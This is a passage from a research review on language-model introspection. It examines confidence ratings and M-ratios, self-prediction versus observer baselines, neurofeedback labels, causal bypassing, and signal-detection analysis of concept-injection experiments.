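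Much of the pattern later proved to come from errors by the program that marked the answers. The program accepted an answer only if its similarity to one on a list was at least 0.85 out of 1. If the list contains "Canberra" and a model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the similarity is only 0.36 and the program marks the answer wrong. Cacioli compared the program's verdicts with human judgements and found that it had rejected correct answers at a rate of 53% for one model and 26% for another. The errors affected the wordiest model most. The third version corrects many of them. For TriviaQA the rank correlation weakens to −0.80, for Natural Questions it disappears (0.00), and Cacioli no longer claims an inverse link.

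Scoring errors can lower a model's apparent accuracy and also make its confidence look more informative than it is. If the scorer rejects long answers, and long answers have different token probabilities from short ones, confidence will help predict how the scorer marks an answer even when it does little to predict whether the answer is correct. This may be why Mistral's results changed so much. On geography questions, the share of uncertainty about correctness that its confidence removed fell from 32% to 18% after the correction, while Gemma's rose from 7% to 8%.

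The study had safeguards that many other studies lack. Cacioli registered the analysis in advance for three of the four models, calculated confidence intervals from 2,000 resamples and repeated the analysis on a second dataset. None of this could reveal the problem, because the answers to the second dataset went through the same scorer.

Several findings survived the correction:

- Confidence is about twice as informative for some models as for others, and Gemma's is the least informative on both datasets.
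- Science and technology is the weakest of six subjects for all four models.
- Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 makes the models less accurate, but for three of the four it hardly changes how informative their confidence is.
- Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raises accuracy from 58% to 83% for the instruction-trained Llama and from 63% to 80% for Gemma.

Even these numbers are provisional, because human judges found that 18% of the answers the corrected scorer still rejects are right, and this rate differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

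### Other M-ratios with the same problem

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, reports M-ratios that are open to the objection from the study above. Quantisation means storing a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Cacioli gave the same 3,000 TriviaQA questions to two versions of the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B, one with 16 bits per weight and one with about five.

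| Subject | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.35 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Geography | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| History | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Arts | 0.61 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The subjects' rankings by M-ratio were uncorrelated between the two formats, while their ranking by AUROC stayed the same. Cacioli concludes that quantisation changes d′ by different amounts in different subjects, and that these changes carry over to the M-ratio.

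But these are open-ended questions again, with token probabilities as the measure of confidence, so d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table. The M-ratios average 1.00 over the eight cells. They vary widely, but this doesn't necessarily answer the objection, because a ratio fixed near 1 would also vary widely if it were measured with a lot of noise. The measurements were probably noisy, since d′ was never above 0.89.

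The study's history also suggests noise. It began as an attempt to improve the model's confidence on science questions, because science had the lowest M-ratio (0.79) in an earlier sample in the five-bit format. In the new sample, science had the highest M-ratio in that same format, so the change of format can't explain the reversal. A later passage says that arts was lowest in both samples, which contradicts the study's introduction. The training did not measurably improve meta-d′ in science.

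In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer multiple-choice and mathematics questions and to write down their confidence as a number. They report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92. They calculate d′ by comparing how often the confidence ratings exceed a threshold after right answers and after wrong ones, and they calculate meta-d′ in much the same way. Their d′ therefore doesn't measure how well a model does the task, and the ratio can't show how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. Their findings about the ratings themselves don't depend on meta-d′.

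### Spoken confidence and token probabilities

The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of all its ratings. These were nearly always round numbers such as 90, 95 or 100, and no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100, which the prompt defined as absolute certainty, on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

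The models still preferred round numbers when Dai and Wang tried unusual scales. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 19% of the numbers are multiples of five, but every model chose one at least 58% of the time. Up to 21% of the ratings were clearly outside the scale. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings clustered near the top.

A confidence scale from 0 to 20 gave slightly higher M-ratios than one from 0 to 100, for example 0.95 instead of 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Since these M-ratios are hard to interpret, the increase may not mean better self-monitoring. But it suggests that researchers shouldn't compare the M-ratios of two models that used different scales.

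Small models use an even narrower range of ratings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that gave nearly the highest possible rating more than 90% of the time. Their ratings separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance. Probes (simple classifiers trained on the models' activations) reached AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same questions, so the activations contained information about correctness that was missing from the ratings.

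Token probabilities also tend to predict correctness better than spoken ratings do, but they are part of the calculation that produces the answer, not reports. This makes them much like the evidence in the first-order model of confidence, and Cacioli accordingly calls the average log-probability a measure of fluency. A study of introspection should test the spoken rating, even when it is the worse predictor.

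Spoken ratings seem to depend on something inside the network, as introspection requires. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traced their origin in Gemma 3 27B and two other models by changing, swapping and blocking activations. As the model finishes its answer, the network gathers information from the answer's tokens and stores it at the position right after the answer. It retrieves this information when someone asks for a rating. The stored state also explained differences between ratings that token probabilities did not. It is less clear what the stored state represents.

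In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered questions, rated their confidence and later decided whether to give each answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted this decision substantially better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, changing the activations along a direction associated with reported confidence also changed how often the model abstained. Kumaran concludes that reported confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer.

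If this is right, a rating could be a poor guide to the truth and still accurately report the model's readiness to answer. Researchers who compare ratings only with correctness would miss this. The evidence would be most convincing if the earlier rating were not in the model's context when it decides whether to answer, because a model that has just written "60%" may abstain to be consistent with its own text. Kumaran found that activations just after the answer predicted the decision, but this doesn't rule out that simpler explanation, since the same activations help to produce the rating.

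### Does a model predict its own mistakes better than other models do?

Confidence can also predict accuracy because some questions look harder than others. Anyone can guess, without knowing anything about a model, that it is more likely to get a question about a minor medieval treaty wrong than one about the capital of France. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimated how much such clues in the question contribute to successful predictions of when a model will give a false answer. After controlling for them, it found that the model's awareness of itself contributed much less than earlier work had reported.

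A more direct test is to ask whether a model predicts its own correctness better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of them would answer correctly in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. From the question alone, Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. These percentages are less impressive than they look. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have done equally well. The AUROC doesn't reward this habit:

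| Whose answers | Who predicts | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When shown only the question, Qwen predicted its own performance slightly better than Llama did, but Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama's performance. When the predictor could also see the answer, Qwen made better predictions for both models. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. With that knowledge, Qwen can judge whether Llama's answers are correct without knowing anything about Llama.

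Training might have hidden some self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without that training. Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.633 when predicting its own correctness, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.844 when predicting Mistral's. But Qwen3-8B is the stronger model, so it is fairer to compare the average self-prediction with the average prediction about another model. Every model appears equally often as predictor and as target in both averages, so differences in general ability cancel out. The five self-predictions average 0.685 and the 20 predictions about other models average 0.694, which shows no advantage for self-prediction.

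When a model predicts whether an answer will be correct, training on other models' results seems to help it more than being the model that answers. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own record of right and wrong answers and another on the records of eight models, including its own. The second copy predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

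Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons of this kind can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, any two of the three main models in their study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Any information in a model's activations about its own success will therefore usually predict another model's success too.

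Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either the model's own activations or another model's, taken from the end of the question. On the complete test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, each model's own activations gave better predictions in all three datasets. The advantage averaged about 5% of the gap between the best competing score and a perfect one. On mathematics questions, there was still no advantage.

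This difference makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends partly on its own training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is mostly visible in the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions was also absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve the fact.

The effect is small, however. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, to the rivals, Gemma's advantage on TriviaQA was 0.034, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53 instead of 0.50. Choosing questions on which the models disagree also puts the rivals at a disadvantage, because signs in a rival's activations that it will succeed now suggest that Gemma will fail. This may explain part of the gap. But it would still mean that activations carry information specific to one model, since features of the question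 alone wouldn't consistently favour a model's own activations.

A probe only shows that this information is present. Researchers train it on thousands of answers that they have marked right or wrong, and the model's own confidence ratings may not depend on what the probe finds. Some small models report nearly full confidence on more than 90% of questions, so their ratings can't contain much of this information.

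## Could the model have worked out its report without looking inward?

Psychologists first asked this question about people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people explained their own behaviour. They argued that people mostly arrive at these explanations by applying general theories about what causes what, much as they would when explaining someone else's behaviour.

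In one of their experiments, 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read a version without the description saw it afterwards and predicted almost the same effect. They couldn't have remembered an effect they never experienced, so the other students' reports needn't have come from memory either.

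In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and later said whether these had influenced their answers in a word association task. Outsiders who had only read about the experiment judged which pairs would have an influence. Their judgements correlated with the participants' reports, but the judgements and the reports were both slightly negatively correlated with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that if participants and observers give the same reports, we need not assume that the participants have privileged knowledge.

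This suggests a test for any self-report. Give an observer everything the reporter has except inner access, and calculate

advantage = accuracy of the reporter − accuracy of the observer

A positive advantage suggests that the reporter used information the observer lacked. An advantage of zero is harder to interpret. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett & Wilson's control group* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Nisbett and Wilson's participants and observers tied because both did badly. If both had done well, the participants might still have been introspecting, but their accuracy couldn't have shown whether they were.

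Nisbett and Wilson admit that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and that people might do better if someone alerted them in advance. Their claim covers only the causes of behaviour. In a passage quoted in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, they accept that people know better than observers what they are feeling and planning.

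People can be more accurate than observers even about how they made a choice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine ways, such as size and nearby traffic, then report how much weight they had given each one. The reported weights correlated at 0.80 on average with weights estimated from the choices. Observers who saw the same choices, and were paid more for accuracy, scored 0.17 lower. When the choices were between films, participants scored 0.57 and observers scored 0.25 lower than that.

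The participants may have had other private knowledge, such as knowing that they had always hated traffic. Observers whose backgrounds were similar to the participant's did no better than other observers, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule out knowledge that only the participant had. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, which may partly explain why they did better than Nisbett and Wilson's participants.

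### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to language models. They asked a model, for example, what the second character of its reply would be if it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would reply "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer this question without writing out any reasoning. The researchers checked its answer by giving it the phrase in a separate conversation.

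Models were bad at this at first, so the researchers fine-tuned each one, training it further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. The test used six datasets that were not part of this training.

| Whose replies | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
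| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But the weaker GPT-3.5 had a self-prediction advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

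The models also got better at predicting how likely their possible answers were, although the training examples contained only the most likely answer. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. In a task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training to predict another model reduced it only to 21.3.

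In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what the model would say. On new prompts where its replies had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

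Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The network would first compute the reply it would give, "Fuji", and then extract the second character in later layers. This would also explain why the models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a reply, perhaps because a network can't compute a long text before producing its first word. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to pressure, such as a user asking "Are you sure?". Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

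Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation provides privileged access, but they do not accept that it is second-order, because the model extracts the answer from an ordinary computation. A model that predicts its reply by computing it also describes a hypothetical reply rather than a state it is in, even though it uses an internal route. Similarly, someone who is asked which film they would choose can imagine choosing and report the result without learning anything about how they choose.

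Song and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of privileged self-access, but their own definition makes this doubtful. An outsider with access to Llama could give it the phrase, read the reply and get the second character right nearly every time, using about the same amount of computation. Binder and colleagues concede that it would be simpler to run the model.

The advantage might also depend on how similar the predicting model is to its target. A slightly altered copy of Llama would probably predict Llama well by simulating itself, even without access to the original. GPT-4o differs more from Llama, so simulating itself would work less well. Comparing Llama's predictions about itself with those of a closely related model would help to separate the effect of self-access from that of similarity.

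### Guessing the temperature

Self-simulation can't explain a correct report of the sampling temperature, because that setting takes effect only after the network has finished its calculation. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini about its temperature directly, it usually denied having one, and it sometimes confused it with body temperature. It did better after writing a sentence it could judge. Anyone else could judge the same sentence, so this case is well suited to an observer test.

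Song and colleagues first tested whether the reports depend on the temperature or only on the style of the text. They asked two GPT models and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). Some prompts asked for a factual sentence, some for a crazy one, and some didn't specify a style. They ran every combination three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the actual temperature. Three of them also reported a high temperature more often when the sentence was about a fictional creature.

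In the observer test, Song and colleagues used only sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. They compared three judgements:

- the model judges its own sentence in the same reply,
- the same model sees the sentence and its prompt in a new conversation,
- a different model sees the sentence and its prompt.

None was more accurate than chance, and in a new conversation, models judged their own sentences no better than other models'. If it helped a model to recognise that a word was improbable by its own standards, which differ from another model's, it should have judged its own sentences better.

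Reporters and observers again tie, and both do badly. The tie doesn't show that an observer can match an accurate report of temperature, because the reports weren't accurate. So the weaker claim that the models can report their temperature at all also fails, at least with these prompts.

Comșa and Shanahan presented their case as a conceptual example and said that measuring accuracy would take a more rigorous study. They also noted that any model could continue another model's conversation as if it were its own. To reduce this worry, they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single reply, but an outsider could still read the sentence. Their best defence is that, on some philosophical accounts, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference that they use for other people's. On those accounts, the process could still be called introspection if an observer did equally well,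 though the judgement would have to be accurate.

### Predicting labels made from activations

A model's activations are a better target than its temperature, because the information is at least inside the network. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a signal from their own brain and learn to regulate it. They gave a model a series of sentences, each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence.

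The labels come from a direction in the space of activations. If h stands for the activations for a sentence and w for the direction, each sentence gets a score

score = w · h

and the researchers divide the scores into two groups. The sentences describe everyday actions, some of them unethical. In one version, w comes from a probe trained to tell the unethical actions from the others. In another, it is a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. Models often predicted the labels correctly, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that they can monitor their activations.

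A model may be able to infer the labels from the sentences alone. One sentence in the dataset is about telling a crying baby that she is loved, and a matching one has "hated" instead of "loved". If the label roughly means "unethical", a model can work out the rule from the examples and apply it using only the text. Similarly, a person who knows a typical heart rate can give a good count of their heartbeats without feeling them.

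Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. For the probe version, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defines a direction, and the new labels still depend entirely on the model's activations, but they no longer correspond to an obvious meaning. A model that could read its activations along any direction should still be able to learn these labels. Instead, accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label, both in Llama-3.1-8B, which Ji-An and colleagues had also used, and in two other models.

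For the principal components, they trained an observer on input embeddings, the fixed numbers that a model looks up for each token before any layer has processed the sentence. They averaged these over each sentence, which discards even the word order. Simple probes trained on these averages, with as many examples as the model had received in its prompt, predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

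Ji-An and colleagues have a possible reply to the shuffling result. They argue that models can monitor only some directions, which they call a "metacognitive space", and compare this to neuroscience findings that brain signals are easier to learn to control if they follow natural patterns of activity. A direction from shuffled labels might lie outside this space, in which case failing to read it would show that the ability is limited, not that it is absent. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the principal components, which follow the main patterns of activity and which the input probes could predict. The directions that the models can report seem to be the ones that can also be predicted from the text.

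A similar problem affects experiments in which a model tries to control its activations. Ji-An and colleagues told models to raise or lower a score computed from their activations, and found that they could do so to some extent. Singh and colleagues reply that a model can do this by writing sentences with the right content. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by having a second model write the sentences while the score still comes from the first model's activations. The second model has no access to those activations, but it can still learn from the scores in the conversation. The study finds only limited control.

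### Predicting which belief will win

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) tested a state that seems closer to what people mean by introspection. A model knows that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The researchers used the activations to calculate the strength of each belief across the layers, and divided the results into three groups. They then gave the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases.

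Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings of two names, either "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". The probes received no other part of the prompt, so their input contained no sign of a conflict. The table shows how often the probes correctly predicted the strength of the original belief (Paris) and of the contradicting one (Rome).

| Who predicts | Llama, original | Llama, contradicting | Gemma, original | Gemma, contradicting |
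|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Probe on "France" and "Rome" | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Probe on "Paris" and "Rome" | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The probes did at least as well as the models in every column. Singh and colleagues suspect that the probes rely on simple properties such as how often a name appears in text, since models remember facts about common names better. The differences for Llama are only 0.01 to 0.04, about as large as the variation between repetitions. The probes also learned from half of a set of 900 examples, many more than 30. The results therefore support the idea that the names contain enough information to do as well as the models, but they are weaker evidence that the probes use this information more efficiently.

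Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether the models were only matching patterns in the text by injecting activations that represented the contradicting answer and leaving the prompt unchanged. The models' reports shifted towards that answer. The researchers consider this evidence that the reports depend on the internal state.

The injection shows that the reports depend on something inside the network, which the input probes could not show. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model guessing from the names would respond the same way. Such a model might usually predict a strong belief when the contradicting name is familiar. Changing its internal representation of that name would then change its guess, even if it had no representation of how strongly it believes anything.

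### When training produces both the state and the report

Even a report that no outsider could have guessed may not depend on the state it describes. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how this can happen. To show that a report depends on a state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. They hope that the causes run like this:

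intervention → state → report

But the intervention may also affect the report directly:

intervention → state, and separately intervention → report

The report is then accurate and changes with the state, although the state doesn't cause it. For example, training a model to take risks may also teach it to produce the sentence "I am risk-seeking". If the model somehow stopped taking risks, it would still produce that sentence.

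Both researchers had worked on an experiment that faces this problem. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as ceiling height. For each character the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total:

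total = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + w₅ · x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's qualities on a common scale. The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights that the models actually used from 5,000 new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they were weighing each quality.

| Correlation with the weights a model actually used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
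|---|---|---|
| Weights behind the training examples | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the trained model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights the original, untrained model reported | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights reported after practice on other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The models couldn't have relied on common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The low correlations for the untrained models confirm this. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation.

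None of this rules out causal bypassing, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge. While learning from the examples, the network may have stored the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings and later recalled it like any other fact. Comparison with the untrained models doesn't test this explanation, because they had neither the preference nor the stored fact. The use of characters makes the explanation more plausible. People can learn what a friend likes by watching the friend make 50 choices, and describing what they learned isn't introspection.

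The final row of the table shows results after further training, in which the models saw the correct weights for half of the characters and then reported the weights for the other half. This training could have improved introspection, but it could equally have improved recall of stored facts or taught the models how to use the scale. It also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, raising correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. For these characters, the models are unlikely to have bypassed introspection through the original training. But they relied on their own ideas of what such characters would like, so an outsider with common sense might have guessed many of the weights.

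A stored fact is a good explanation for reports about lasting preferences but a poor one for Binder and colleagues' results, because no training example gives the second character of a reply to a new prompt. But their experiment doesn't show whether the model knows anything about how it arrives at a reply, which is what Plunkett and colleagues wanted to find out.

Causal bypassing can occur without training. A hint in the prompt may change a model's answer and separately make the model mention the hint. Naming an injected concept has the same problem, since a vector for bread may simply make a model talk about bread. Morris and Plunkett at first thought that Lindsey's question about whether anything had been injected avoided this problem, because a vector for capital letters is unrelated to the idea of an injection. They later added a note saying that this might be wrong.

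### When an observer knows too much or too little

An observer test can be so strict that no ordinary state would pass. A network's activations follow from its weights and its input, so an outsider with both and enough computing time could calculate them exactly. Singh and colleagues require a report to depend on more than the input provides. Taken literally, this would rule out every state except those an experimenter alters from outside. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the observer no more computation than the model uses. Once trained, a simple probe on input embeddings is well within that limit, so it is a fair observer.

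But even if an observer that uses little compute does as well as the model, the tie doesn't show how the model produced its report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate privileged access. If someone hasn't eaten since yesterday, everyone in the room can guess that the person is hungry, but the person still knows it by feeling it. Likewise, the input can determine a state that the model then reads internally. Singh and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they claim only that the existing results don't require privileged access.

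The cases that the observer gets wrong could be more informative. Suppose a probe and a model are each right 90% of the time. A model that uses the same clues as the probe should usually fail on the same cases, while a model that reads its own state should often be right where the clues mislead the probe. Ashuach and colleagues used a related idea when they tested predictions of correctness on questions where two models' results differed.

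The reporter's advantage also means little if the observer is too weak. Under Binder and colleagues' definition, the observer has the reporter's training data, but the untrained models in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment had never seen the characters' choices. Another model trained on the same choices would be a stronger observer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini learned from the same 5,000 examples, so one could check whether GPT-4o mini's reports match GPT-4o's weights as well as GPT-4o's own reports do. If so, the reports would probably reflect what both models had learned about the characters.

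Singh and colleagues note that the weights are hidden only from an observer confined to a single conversation. Anyone who can ask the model for more choices can estimate them, as the researchers did. The self-reports might still take fewer queries, since the researchers used 50 choices per character to estimate the weights but only ten requests for a report. The LessWrong post recommends giving observers more of a system's history than the system itself has, so that it can't outperform them merely because they lacked information.

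Comparisons between models have another weakness when the task is to explain activations. Singh and colleagues point out that a network already works with its own activations, while another network would first have to learn to translate them. The first network should therefore have an advantage because of how it is built, whether or not it monitors itself.

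## When a model says it notices a change, is it only more inclined to say yes?

Concept injection prevents a model from working out the answer from the prompt, but the injected vector could still make "yes" more likely without the model noticing anything.

### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey told each model that half of the trials would contain an injected "thought". After a scripted "Ok" from the model, Lindsey asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer. Lindsey tried four strengths at a range of layers, with 50 trials for each combination. The injected words included "dust", "secrecy" and "volcanoes".

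Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a hit, an answer had to be coherent, claim to have noticed an injected thought and name the right concept. The claim also had to come no later than the first mention of the concept, so an answer that discussed volcanoes before reporting an injection didn't count. At low strengths, models usually reported nothing. At high strengths, the concept dominated the answers, and a model injected with "vegetables" replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. On one trial, the model denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean was calm.

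Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded most often, on about 20% of trials, when the injection was made at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. On 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

### What these rates mean for sensitivity and bias

Ten hits in 50 trials and no false alarms in 100 become 10.5/51 (20.6%) and 0.5/101 (0.5%) after the standard correction. This gives

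d′ = z(20.6%) − z(0.5%) = −0.82 + 2.58 = 1.76

c = −½(−0.82 − 2.58) = 1.70

Opus 4.1's answers separate trials with an injection from trials without one fairly well, but its criterion is very cautious, even though it had been told that half of the trials contained an injection. An observer with the same d′ and a neutral criterion would get 81% of trials right, while Opus 4.1 got about 60% right because it nearly always said no. People who count only the heartbeats they are sure of lower their scores in a similar way.

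The value of d′ depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which 100 trials can't measure precisely. A model with a 3% false-alarm rate still has about a 5% chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, and with the observed hit rate of 20%, its d′ would be about 1.0. The hit rate is also uncertain, because ten hits in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 33%, and picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate the hit rate. But even 11% hits and 3% false alarms would give a d′ of about 0.65.

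The scoring, however, can understate how well the model detects injections, because a hit requires the right concept while any claim to detect something counts as a false alarm. Opus 4.1 may therefore have said "yes" on more than 20% of injected trials. If it said "yes" on 30%, its d′ for detection alone would be about 2.1.

This asymmetry matters more for models that often say yes. Lindsey ranks models by their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate. Suppose a model says "yes" on 60% of injected trials and 40% of sham trials, and names the right concept in half of its "yes" responses on injected trials. Its net score is 30% − 40%, or −10 points, although its yes-or-no answers have a d′ of about 0.5. Lindsey found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, gave many false alarms and never had a positive net score. Lindsey concluded that later training is key to eliciting introspection,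 but some of the difference between base models and models with later training could come from the scoring.

Later training also changes the criterion. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in the experiment, and versions trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing d′ between models when either the hit rate or the false-alarm rate is at its limit. Its models identified almost every item they had imagined, so differences in d′ reflected only false alarms. The released Claude models have a false-alarm rate at its lower limit, so differences in d′ reflect only hits. A model with few hits may be insensitive or just reluctant to say yes.

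A single pair of rates also can't show whether the evidence follows the bell curves that d′ assumes. Some concepts went undetected at injection strengths that were sufficient for others. If Opus 4.1 nearly always detects a few concepts and almost never detects the rest, a d′ of 1.76 describes neither group. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which studies when models decide to act, instead plots how often a model says yes against the strength of the evidence. The steepness of the curve reflects sensitivity, and its position reflects the criterion. Injection strength could be used as the measure of evidence here, but only up to the point where the answers become incoherent.

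### What the unrelated questions rule out

Lindsey checked for a general push towards "yes" by asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strength used in the main experiment, Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often.

The vector might also push the model toward saying yes indirectly. If it makes the model inclined to talk about volcanoes, claiming to detect a thought about volcanoes is an easy way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept even if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported injections on 18% of 50 trials, so this explanation seems unlikely.

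The result was less reassuring when Lindsey asked a vaguer question, whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections. "Yes" answers rose from 20% without an injection to 42% with one, a d′ of about 0.6, but only two of the 50 answers on injected trials suggested any awareness of the concept. The model may have registered that something was odd without knowing what, or an injection may make "yes" more likely whenever the model is unsure. Questions about breathing underwater can't test the second explanation, because the model is certain of the answer.

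Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, looked for both a general bias towards "yes" and one specific to this kind of experiment. They repeated the experiment on models with publicly available weights and found that the results depended strongly on the prompt. Some evidence of introspection remained after their controls.

### How an explanatory document changed the answers

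In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They applied each vector only while the model processed the first part of the conversation and removed it before asking about an injection, so the model could detect the injection only through what it had stored from the earlier text. They measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", rather than collecting written answers, and averaged it over nine concepts.

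With a prompt much like Lindsey's, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a network can access its earlier states and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Model and prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | d′ | c |
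|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, no document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-32B, with document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama-70B, with document | 97% | about 73% | −1.3 | −1.2 |

(The 73% follows from the accuracy that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report. The values of d′ and c treat average probabilities as if they were rates of "yes" answers.)

The document made Qwen much less cautious, but this explains little of the increase in hits. If only the criterion had moved, and by enough to produce 0.8% false alarms, hits would have risen to between 1% and 2%. So on the usual assumptions, most of the change is in sensitivity. The researchers applied the vector to the document too, which gave the vector more tokens to act on, but meaningless filler of the same length had only a small effect.

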